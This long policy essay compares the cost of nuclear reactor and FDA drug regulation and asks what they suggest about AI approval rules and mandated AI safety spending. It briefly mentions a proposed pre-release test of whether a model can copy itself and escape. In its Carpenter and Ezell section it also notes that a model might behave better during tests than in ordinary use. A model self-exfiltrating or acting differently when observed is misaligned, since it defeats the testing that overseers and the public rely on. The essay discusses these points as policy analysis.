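V is the volume of the part, Q is the plant's electrical output, f is the fraction of the volume a material fills, and p is the material's price. The last term is labour, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume one worker installs in an hour. A worker who earns $40 an hour and places half a cubic metre of concrete an hour adds $80 to the cost of each cubic metre. If the rate falls to a quarter of a cubic metre an hour, the labour cost doubles to $160, although the building and the wage are the same.

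Most of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from falling labor productivity. The containment's design did not change, but workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Productivity across American construction fell by only about 14 percent. In nuclear construction, it dropped most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

Rules contributed to the slowdown. In the 1970s the NRC's quality standards became much more specific about steps such as pouring concrete and testing reinforcing bars, and the agency began stationing inspectors permanently at construction sites. Builders had to document far more of their work. However, interviews with workers found that craft labourers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools had not arrived, the work area was overcrowded, or the schedules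 of different trades clashed. In a survey at six plants, a lack of materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time.

A design change between 1987 and 2017 caused about 80 percent of the containment's total cost increase since 1976. Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, cools itself in an emergency by natural air flow, without pumps or quick action by operators. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. The two layers had previously shared the load, but now each had to support itself, so the steel became five times as thick. The new design allowed cheaper steel and faster installation of the shell, but the extra material cost far more than this saved.

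To explain the whole increase from 1976 to 2017, Eash-Gates and colleagues sorted the changes under three main headings.

| Heading | What it covers | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Safety interference | Inspections and quality checks that slowed work on site | About 30% |
| "Worsening despite doing" | Low morale, missing tools and other losses on site that no rule required | About 40% |
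| Research and development | New designs and new ways of working | About 30% |

The claim that regulation caused about a third of the rise in nuclear costs usually rests on the 30 percent for safety interference. That figure covers only the direct cost of the containment, which was 3 to 4 percent of the cost of the plant. It also leaves out any influence of safety rules under the other two headings, although safety was one of the goals of the new design and changing rules may have hurt morale. If half of the increase under those headings also came from safety rules, the regulatory share would be 65 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues assigned the causes by engineering judgement, checked against patents and journal papers, so the 30 percent is an estimate, unlike the measured fall in productivity.

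Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automating on-site work could cut the containment's 2017 cost by 34 percent, but the containment would still cost about 30 percent more than in 1976, mainly because it now has two shells.

### Why a late rule costs more than an early one

The database describes a typical plant, so it can't show what happens when a rule changes halfway through a project. Ford and Taylor built a simulation to study this in *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects* (2006), and later developed a related one with Reinschmidt to study licensing.

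Ford and Taylor divide a project into work packages. A crew completes each package and an inspector checks it. Packages that fail are redone, and this rework can also create unplanned work. For example, if the steel inside a concrete column turns out to be too thin, the builder has to replace the column, repair the beams that rested on it, and put up temporary supports in the meantime.

Let f be the fraction of checked packages that crews have to redo, and s the number of new packages that each of these creates. For every 100 packages checked, 100 × (1 − f) leave the project's backlog and 100 × f × s join it. The project stops making progress when the two are equal, which happens when

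f × (1 + s) = 1

If every faulty package must be redone and also creates one new package, the project stalls when half the work fails inspection. If it creates three new packages, the project stalls when a quarter fails. Above these failure rates, the backlog grows however hard the crews work.

The number of checks rises steeply well before the project stalls. When s is 1, Ford and Taylor's equation implies that a project of 100 packages needs 125 checks in total if 10 percent of the work fails, 250 if 30 percent fails, and 500 if 40 percent fails.

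This makes the timing of a rule important. If a new rule adds five packages to the project with a 10 percent failure rate, and the builder knows about it from the start, the project takes 131 checks instead of 125. If the rule instead arrives when half the work is done, crews may have to open up finished work to comply. If 30 percent of packages fail from then on as a result, the project takes 200 checks. The rule adds 5 percent to the work in the first case and 60 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest requirement can become very expensive as a backfit.

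Deadlines make this worse. In the simulation, the failure rate rises when the remaining work needs more time than the schedule allows, because people in a hurry make more mistakes. Ford and Taylor found that adjusting the deadline in response to the project's progress, or quickly moving workers to the largest backlog, could prevent a collapse.

Ford and Taylor examined 1,370 progress reports on 52 plants under construction from 1977 to 1982. In 37 percent of them, the plant had made no net progress since the previous report, and in 5 percent it was further from completion than before. The second reactor at Limerick in Pennsylvania was further from completion in October 1980 than in May 1979, and its owner told the NRC that design changes and new regulatory requirements had increased the scope of the work.

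The clearest example is the Shoreham plant on Long Island. In 1971, after the regulator had approved Shoreham's design, a new regulation required supports for all the pipes in a nuclear plant. Construction began in 1972, and the builders had to design and install the supports as they went along. They could have included them much more cheaply a few years earlier. Shoreham eventually cost $5 billion, compared with an original estimate of $217 million, and never operated. The pipe supports were only one of many reasons for the overrun.

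Such a spiral can also start without a new rule. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, work stopped for five years from 1980 because workers had raised safety concerns about the design. The owner then replaced nearly three million feet of cable and 8,000 pipe supports. Ford and Taylor also lacked the data to fit their simulation to a particular project, so they chose reasonable values and showed that the result resembled the history of one Watts Bar reactor. The simulation therefore shows how a backfit could multiply costs, but not how much of the historical increase came from backfits.

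### The same reactor under different regulators

Comparing one design in two countries avoids some of these problems, because the builders start from nearly the same drawings. Heikkilä (2025) did this for two pairs of plants in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, using an MIT cost model that scales the old Department of Energy figures to a new plant's dimensions and updates the prices.

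Her first pair of plants uses the EPR, a large European reactor. China built two at Taishan, and Britain is building two at Hinkley Point C. In the model, the British plant has an overnight cost of $7,300 per kilowatt and the Chinese plant $2,300.

Most of the $5,000 gap comes from Chinese wages and prices. Before adjusting for these, Heikkilä's figure for Taishan was $6,900 per kilowatt, so differences in design and site account for about $400, or 8 percent of the gap. The largest single item is the instrument and control system. Hinkley Point C needs an analogue system as well as a digital one, which adds about $330 million for the reactor and turbine together. A taller outer containment adds another $177 million.

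This probably understates what British rules cost. The model includes only a handful of the changes to Hinkley Point C, while Heikkilä cites a report that the rules required 7,000. *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), a report by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, quotes the project's managing director as saying that those changes required 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete than planned. In Heikkilä's model, the plant needs only about 10 percent more steel and 6 percent more concrete than Taishan. The baselines differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model misses much of the cost.

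Actual costs have also diverged much more than the modelled ones. Taishan cost about $3,220 per kilowatt, and Hinkley Point C could reach about $17,300. When Heikkilä allowed for delays and mistakes, her estimate for Hinkley Point C rose to $11,500, leaving $5,800 unexplained. She also assumed that Taishan would have no supplier delays and no changes to its main buildings and reactor equipment, so we cannot tell from her model whether a steadier regulator or a better supply chain kept the Chinese plant cheap.

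Taishan shows that a reactor with elaborate safety systems need not cost as much as it does in Europe, but those systems may be expensive even in China. Pielke puts the cost of the newest Chinese-designed reactors at about $1,300 per kilowatt, well under half that of the EPRs at Taishan. Some of the difference is due to imported parts and the builders' inexperience with the EPR.

The second pair of reactors is Korean. The APR1400 operates in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The APR1000 is a smaller model that its makers adapted to European requirements. It has a second containment around the first and a core catcher, which is a structure under the reactor that holds and cools the fuel if it melts through. Heikkilä estimates an overnight cost of $10,400 per kilowatt for the APR1000 and $7,300 for the APR1400.

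Heikkilä attributes a significant part of this difference to two European features, the second containment and the core catcher, but her figures suggest that plant size matters more. The two plants cost almost the same in total, about $10.4 billion and $10.3 billion, and the smaller one produces 29 percent less power. The second containment costs $156 million and the core catcher $71 million, or about $230 per kilowatt together. Even if indirect costs more than double that amount, the two features explain only about a sixth of the difference. Larger buildings for the turbine, auxiliary systems and waste add about $270 per kilowatt in direct costs. European fire and safety rules may account for some of their extra size, but Heikkilä could not separate these effects from ordinary differences in design.

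The core catcher could matter more through its effect on the schedule. Builders have to install it before they can pour the upper part of the containment, which delays that step from month 14 to month 24 in the model. Total building time is still about five and a half years for both plants, because other work continues in the meantime. The effect may be greater if the core catcher runs late, since it takes 20 months instead of 10 in the median case with delays. Heikkilä had to assume the 10-month figure because no one has published detailed figures for this type.

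The actual cost of the APR1400 also varies by country. Under the same Korean companies, two reactors in South Korea cost about $2,400 per kilowatt and four in the United Arab Emirates cost about $5,700. Differences in wages, supply chains, experience and regulators can therefore more than double the cost of one design. The figures are uncertain because the Korean companies have refused to release their financial records for the Emirates project.

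### Review time, fees and Vogtle

All of these comparisons concern what the rules require a company to build and how. The licensing procedure also imposes costs, including those from the time a regulator takes to decide and the fees it charges. A country could speed up its reviews or simplify its requirements without doing the other.

Regulatory fees are a small part of the cost of a new American reactor. Pielke estimates that a company pays $50 million to $100 million in fees before construction starts, and $100 million is 0.4 percent of a $25 billion project.

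Review time matters more, though how much more is open to dispute. Pielke reports that reviews average six years and sometimes take more than ten. He calculates that if a project costs $10 billion and capital costs 7 percent a year, each extra year of review adds about $700 million, or $315 per kilowatt. This would be right if the company had already spent the $10 billion, but before construction it has usually spent far less. If it had spent $500 million on design, land and the application, a year's delay would cost $35 million, or about $16 per kilowatt. Neither calculation includes other costs of delay, such as keeping a team of engineers together or losing investors who will not wait.

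Some of the delay came from outside the federal agency. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American licensing, found that political and regulatory scrutiny of reactors began to increase around 1970. When a state's involvement in the process was one standard deviation higher, the operating licence took 9 percent longer. State officials did not necessarily cause the delay, since they may have intervened mostly at plants that already had problems.

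The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are the best American test of whether a better licensing procedure is enough to control costs. Both are AP1000s built under the one-step licence. Their estimated cost rose from $14 billion at the start to $25 billion in 2017, or $11,000 per kilowatt, and the final cost was higher. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina, who were building another pair of AP1000s under the same licensing system, abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

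Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at these two sites installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Westinghouse had hoped to save time by making parts of the buildings as steel modules in factories, but crews still had to weld the modules together and add pipes and cables. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that gaps in training and extra quality checks may have cancelled out the benefit.

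Heikkilä's cost model draws on official reports on Vogtle and V.C. Summer and attributes delays in building a modern reactor to late suppliers, human error, design changes, and low productivity. It estimates that a component without an established supply chain has a one in three chance of arriving late. The licence can slow design changes, because a builder who wants to depart from certain parts of the approved design needs the NRC to amend the licence. A one-step licence protects the builder from many rule changes but makes some of the builder's own mistakes more expensive to correct.

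Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt, whose earlier simulation had cast doubt on the one-step licence, concluded in *Impact of Public Policy and Societal Risk Perception* (2012) that smaller, cheaper reactors might not prevent overruns either. Vogtle did overrun, but the evidence from the site points more to slow work and inexperience than to public fear, which drives costs in their model.

### Regulation or construction practice

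In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus, a co-author of the seven-country study, argues that regulation adds more cost through reactor designs than through paperwork and slow reviews. The EPR has two containments and four independent backup cooling systems, and he estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. He thinks no amount of practice will make it as cheap as the French reactors of the 1980s.

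He also argues that American costs rose in two steps, each after a major change in the rules. The first followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling in 1971, when licensing stopped for about two years, and the second followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors completed under the rules introduced after Calvert Cliffs took over two years longer and cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between reactors before and after the accident, because it groups them by when they were finished.

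Overruns in work where nuclear rules should matter least support the view that construction practice is to blame. In *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), a National Academies committee traced the overruns to engineering, purchasing and construction, and above all to the "civil" work on the non-nuclear parts of the plant. The 75 percent of hours that craft workers lost in the 1980s and the wide gap between median and best plants support the same view. Contracts between the companies on a project may also matter. In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modelled the overruns associated with four of the parties, including equipment suppliers and construction subcontractors, and considered what the results imply for how owners should structure contracts.

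This side's usual remedy is to build one design repeatedly. Nordhaus replies that the American industry mostly built variations on two basic types, and costs rose anyway. Eash-Gates and colleagues partly support him. Across 107 American plants, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs with the most capacity, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

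However, only the reactors in these plants were standard. The buildings, pipes and cooling systems around them often differed, and the requirements changed from one plant to the next. So the finding is evidence that a standard reactor alone does not save money, but it is not evidence against the Korean approach of repeating the whole plant under stable rules.

The two sides disagree partly because they classify the same costs differently. A crew left idle while engineers revise a drawing to meet a new rule shows up in the data as low productivity. Eash-Gates and colleagues would count much of that time under "worsening despite doing", while Nordhaus would call it the cost of regulation. Better records of why each crew was waiting would settle some of this disagreement. But Nordhaus most wants to change how much safety the rules demand, and the records would not settle that question.

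Nordhaus points out that the average person within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received about one-sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray, and that several long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health. He concludes that the later rules made a safe technology only slightly safer. But the accident also shows the value of an expensive safety structure, because the plant's containment helped limit the radiation that escaped. A better test would compare the cost of each later requirement with the risk it removed, which neither Nordhaus nor the engineering studies do.

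### American reforms since 2024

Recent reforms try to change both the licensing procedure and the content of the rules. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the NRC to lower its fees for developers of advanced reactors and to speed up some reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. The NRC has also written a separate set of licensing rules, Part 53, for advanced reactors because its older rules were designed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water.

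Cutting an average review from six years to 18 months would save about $1,400 per kilowatt on Pielke's assumptions, or about $70 if the company has spent only $500 million by then. Both savings are much smaller than the overrun at Vogtle, where the estimate had already risen by almost $5,000 per kilowatt by 2017.

No company has yet finished a power reactor that the NRC licensed under these reforms, so their effect on construction costs is unknown. The Energy Innovation Reform Project, a policy group, recommends further changes to the procedure in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (July 2026), including ending mandatory hearings and limiting the NRC's outside safety advisers to new or high-risk questions. It also recommends enough staff for the offices that do the reviews, the change that seems to have helped most when the FDA and the Chinese drug agency sped up their decisions.

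The policy group's recommendation on content is more cautious. The "as low as reasonably achievable" principle requires American nuclear plants to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limits as is reasonable, given the cost. Critics say this gives the regulator no clear point at which to stop asking for more. The group asks the NRC to assess whether the principle is worth keeping, but does not call for its repeal.

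## How the two cases are used in the debate on AI regulation

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in May 2023, one senator suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the "NRC is a great analogy", according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, preferred the FDA. People on every side of the debate have since cited the two agencies, but few cite studies that tried to measure the costs of the agencies' rules.

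### Approval before release

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reproduces the plan that Altman gave the senators. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Altman saw an advantage in the fact that few companies could afford to train such models, because the agency would have fewer firms to watch. Marcus warned that a few large companies could use complicated rules to shield themselves from start-ups.

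The tests Altman proposes would check for harm, not efficacy, so estimates of the drugs lost to the 1962 law are weak evidence about a plan like his. The history of nuclear regulation is more relevant because nothing in his plan would protect developers from rules that change halfway through a project, which was the main complaint about reactor licensing.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI, brought together specialists on drugs and AI to study the FDA. The group thinks approval before sale is potentially the strongest point at which a regulator can act, because a drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA agrees, whereas a large technology company can treat a fine as an ordinary expense. It also argues that approval produces knowledge, citing the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who says that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency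 gave companies a reason to find out. The Drug Efficacy Study supports this, as it found poor evidence for older drugs.

The group takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits a particular application better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of a general model's uses in advance and test each for harm. For general models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, where regulators watch for risks to the whole system. It also accepts that the FDA's rules reduce competition between drug companies.

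One of the group's main proposals is that AI developers show that their products work, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits. This could be expensive, because the same requirement probably accounted for most of the cost of the 1962 law. The group argues that the evidence would be useful but doesn't say how much companies would have to spend to produce it.

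### Drug delays and the White House dispute

Critics of these proposals point to the same two agencies as a warning. Reason, a libertarian magazine, responded to the 2023 hearing by arguing that the NRC had regulated nuclear power nearly to death and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach patients "thanks to the FDA". The article cites no study for either claim. It omits other possible causes of nuclear power's decline, such as the slump in electricity demand and the utilities' own management, and it attributes a drug's whole development time, including laboratory research, to the FDA.

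In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring companies to prove advanced AI models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then promised that Trump would empower innovators, not bureaucracy. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls her statement a subtle retreat from Hassett's.

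The newsletter's writers, who had already opposed AI licensing in 2023, rely mainly on the drug lag. Their chief example is propranolol, the heart drug that reached the United States three years after Europe. They say the FDA did not approve it for angina and high blood pressure until 1978, but in 1975 Wardell and Lasagna dated the angina approval to 1973. Citing unnamed experts, they say delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They say FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands of deaths a decade.

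These estimates cover deaths from delayed drugs and leave out the drugs that companies never developed. The writers do not cite Peltzman's forecast or the comparison with Britain, which are more relevant to a claim about innovation. The drug lag also shrank or reversed in the 1990s while the FDA still required proof of efficacy. The propranolol case is therefore better evidence against slow reviews than against approval itself.

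Their point about competition is stronger, though they do not cite the evidence for it. They argue that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot survive a delayed release the way large companies can. Thomas found much the same among American drug companies, where the smallest lost the most research productivity.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was very different from Hassett's idea. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), companies can choose to give the government their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final text bars using the testing programme to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

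CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had lobbied against the earlier draft. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he calls the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Both men objected to delay, but neither quantified the harm it would do.

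On the day Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit models voluntarily, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to real concern about safety and to business interests, since mandatory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Carpenter found that large drug companies can benefit from approval rules without having influenced the regulator, so a benefit to OpenAI would not prove that business interests motivated its request.

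### Nuclear power as proof that regulation can stop a technology

Some people who want to slow AI find the decline of reactor building encouraging. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, disputes the claim that a long halt to AI would require a worldwide police state or lead to ruin. It argues that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse. According to the group, the NRC instead tightened its rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

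The group thinks American rules also held back reactor research abroad, since countries still build designs that date from before 1970. It says rules or opposition have held back other research too, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It accepts that AI is harder to control in some ways, because researchers can work remotely and anyone can transmit a finished model as software. But leading models need a lot of specialised hardware, which only a few companies can make and which is easy to track.

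AI Impacts is the only participant to estimate what the nuclear rules cost the country. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The cost figure is more than double the 3.8-fold rise in the Energy Information Administration's overnight costs, and AI Impacts does not say whether its figure includes interest and inflation.

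It then supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from new reactors instead of coal plants. If each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, the country would save $16 billion a year. Less air pollution would also prevent thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths a year.

The $20 figure is the weak point. To support it, the group calculates what American reactors would cost if they were as cheap to build as South Korean ones, which cost about a quarter as much, and attributes the difference to regulation. But South Korea also lowered its costs by building one standard design repeatedly. The saving almost disappears if reactors replace natural gas instead of coal.

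Nuclear power is also a weaker precedent for stopping AI than it looks. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The group itself says that powerful AI would probably be extremely valuable to whoever adopts it, so a regulator could not expect weak demand to help stop it. The group is also unsure why the nuclear rules tightened. Activists may have pushed for stricter rules to stop new plants, or the NRC may have had no incentive to encourage them. In the second case, nobody would have intended the result, so it would be harder to repeat on purpose.

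### The claim that oversight need not cost progress

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that a country can have both safety rules and fast progress, because clear rules can speed up development by letting companies plan around them. For drugs, he cites the fall in the FDA's median review time from 26.6 months before the 1992 user fee law to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, while approvals rose.

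This compares a slow approval system with a faster one, so it cannot show how much approval slows innovation compared with having none. It also covers only the review, and trials take far longer, so it only weakly supports his conclusion that good procedures can shorten development as a whole. His discussion of drugs leaves out the studies of the 1962 law.

He also cites a British scheme that lets financial firms try out new products under supervision. Firms in the scheme were authorised 40 percent faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it. Here too the comparison is with slower regulation, and the firms that finished may have been more promising from the start.

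Abiri's most direct evidence comes from China, which has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months during its assessment. Once companies and officials had standardised the documents, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. This example supports the claim that approval delayed an important model and that the delay then shrank with practice, which is weaker than his general claim.

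Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He thinks how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. The faster reviews at the FDA and the Chinese drug agency fit that view, but they do not show that the testing requirement itself is cheap.

### Carpenter's conditions for approval regulation

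In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what makes approval regulation work for drugs and whether AI has the same features. If approval cannot work for AI, a regulator could slow AI a great deal and still fail to make it safe. In their account, the regulator can veto a product and also requires the firm to run the tests on which it bases that decision. Most of the cost comes from the tests, not the agency's decision. They list six conditions for approval to work, but take no position on whether it is worth the cost for drugs.

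To approve a product, a regulator must be able to define it. The FDA regulates a molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Training an AI model further on new data or connecting it to other software can change its risks, and nobody has settled which changes would make it a new product that needs approval. An AI model can also be dangerous before its release because thieves can copy and use it, whereas a failed drug is not used. A regulator might therefore have to approve training as well as sale.

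The regulator must also know which firms to regulate. This is fairly easy for AI now, because a few well-known companies build the most powerful models and the rising cost of training keeps others out. But training methods are becoming more efficient, which could allow many smaller developers to build such models. Companies that adapt someone else's model often lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

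The comparison between AI and drugs is weakest on testing. Regulators know which harms to look for in a drug. For example, they have established ways to measure liver damage and long experience of how often drugs cause it. For AI, it may be impossible to assign probabilities to the harms people fear, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but this covers only the scenarios the testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

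Even good tests are little use if the regulator cannot see whether firms carry them out. A drug company must register a compound before giving it to patients, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians follow the trials. Even so, five years after the FDA approved 2008's new drugs, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies supervise banks more closely, but they employ more than 60,000 examiners to do it. AI oversight has nothing on that scale. The Decoder reports that five large developers have agreed to let CAISI test new models before release, but these agreements are voluntary.

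Approval requirements also fail if firms can develop products in secret. Insurers will not usually pay for an unapproved drug, and nobody can build a reactor unnoticed. AI development is easier to hide, though training a leading model takes so much computing power that its suppliers could probably detect the training. This would not help much if the laboratory were in a country that did not share the information.

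The last condition is that the industry and the institutions around it make the other conditions easier to meet. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers do part of the drug regulator's work by influencing which drugs patients take. AI has no licensed prescribers, and its professional standards are new. If a few large companies continue to control the AI industry, a regulator would at least have fewer firms to supervise.

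Carpenter and Ezell conclude that these conditions may not exist yet for AI but could develop. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as requirements to report on new models. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the paper, adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it easier to experiment. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this plan, a catastrophe could happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

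### How drugs and reactors differ from AI

Drugs and reactors could also be poor guides to how much approval would slow AI. Companies constantly update and replace AI models, while a drug stays the same. Out of Control says that models often last only 10 to 15 months. For a model that lasts a year, a 90-day review would take a quarter of its life, compared with 1.5 percent of a 17-year drug patent, and every new version could need another review. Regulators could offer an easier route for products that resemble one already on sale, as the FDA does for many medical devices. Sacks understood the 2026 order to work similarly, covering only models with a large jump in cyber capabilities.

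Much of the cost of nuclear rules came from applying them to half-built plants. An AI company can change software without demolishing anything, and it can use its computers for other work while a model waits for approval. The nearest equivalent to a backfit would be a rule that forced the company to train a finished model again. That would be expensive, but the company would keep its data centre, whereas a utility that abandons a half-built reactor has little left to use. Software is harder to control after release than a reactor, though, because a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

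Before a trial, the FDA and the drug company agree on an end point, the result that will count as success, so the company knows what it has to prove. AI developers and governments have not agreed on what a safe model must do in a test, so a regulator that began approving models now would probably have to revise its tests often. Its effect might then be closer to that of the nuclear regulator in the 1970s, whose requirements kept changing, than to that of the FDA. The AI Now Institute thinks that AI regulators could borrow the FDA's practice of agreeing on end points for each use. This is difficult for general-purpose models, whose makers rarely make claims specific enough to test.

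The FDA controls drug sales to American patients wherever the drugs are invented, so a company could not escape its rules by moving its laboratory. Foreign AI developers can reach users anywhere over the internet, and governments see the technology as a source of military power. A rule that slowed only American companies could therefore cause the United States to lose its lead, which was Trump's reason for cancelling the signing in May. Carpenter and Ezell agree that countries with rules that are cheaper to follow might attract laboratories and data centres, and they think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. With drugs, however, Europe moved towards the stricter American standard, and the United States did not lower its own.

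Abiri answers the fear of foreign rivals differently, arguing that any lead a country gained by dropping its safety rules would soon disappear. He cites a popular ranking based on users' votes, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But the same figures could support Trump's position, because a short delay could erase such a small lead.

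## How much a required safety share would slow AI capabilities

If a short delay could erase a country's lead in AI, the harm from a required safety share depends heavily on how long the delay would be. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the delay, though two of its inputs are uncertain.

Suppose a developer has a fixed research budget and spends a share s₀ of it on safety and the rest on making its models more capable. A new rule raises the safety share to s₁. The developer's capability inputs then change by a factor of

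(1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀)

and the pace of progress changes by a factor of

[(1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀)]^ε

where ε is the research elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of progress when research inputs change by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, losing 30 percent of the inputs slows progress by 30 percent. With a lower elasticity, it slows progress by less.

For illustration, a rule might raise the share from 5 percent to one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was an appeal rather than a draft law, and it covered a broad range of work, including bias, reliability in new situations and how models work internally.

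Capability inputs fall from 95 to 66.7 percent of the budget, which is 70 percent of their former level. If the elasticity is 1, progress that would have taken 24 months takes about 34. If it is 0.5, the pace falls only to 84 percent of its former level, and the same progress takes about 29 months. The table repeats the calculation for other safety shares, always starting from 5 percent.

| Required safety share | Capability inputs, compared with before | Months for 24 months of progress, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
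|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| One third | 0.70 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 34.2 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 29.1 | 33.1 | 45.6 |

The delay grows faster than the required safety share, because each extra percentage point comes out of a smaller remaining capabilities share. At an elasticity of 1, raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent adds a little over a month, while raising it from a third to a half adds more than 11 months.

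### What developers spend on safety now

The starting point of 5 percent is close to the most detailed figure that any large developer has published. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic broke down its use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 percent.

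News reports differ on what these percentages measure. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources, but Reuters describes them as shares of research compute only. The difference matters because Anthropic also uses a lot of compute to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites the company's share-sale filing, which implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Even if all of that 73 percent was research, 6 percent of research compute would be only about 4.4 percent of the total.

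Gan points out that the 6 percent comes from one week and from staff's best-effort labels. It is also conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Starting the worked example from 6 percent hardly changes the result, while starting from 12 percent shortens the 34 months to about 32.

Other figures are less useful. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, but a count of papers is weak evidence of how companies spend their money. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew. If a company's compute doubled every six months, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be little more than 1 percent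 of its compute two years later.

### How strongly progress depends on research inputs

The elasticity is much harder to estimate than the present safety share. It is probably below 1, because teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and a lab that has to cut back can drop its least promising experiments first.

Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for compute rather than estimating it. He tests values from 0.3 to 1, and over that range the delay in the worked example goes from under 3 months to about 10 months.

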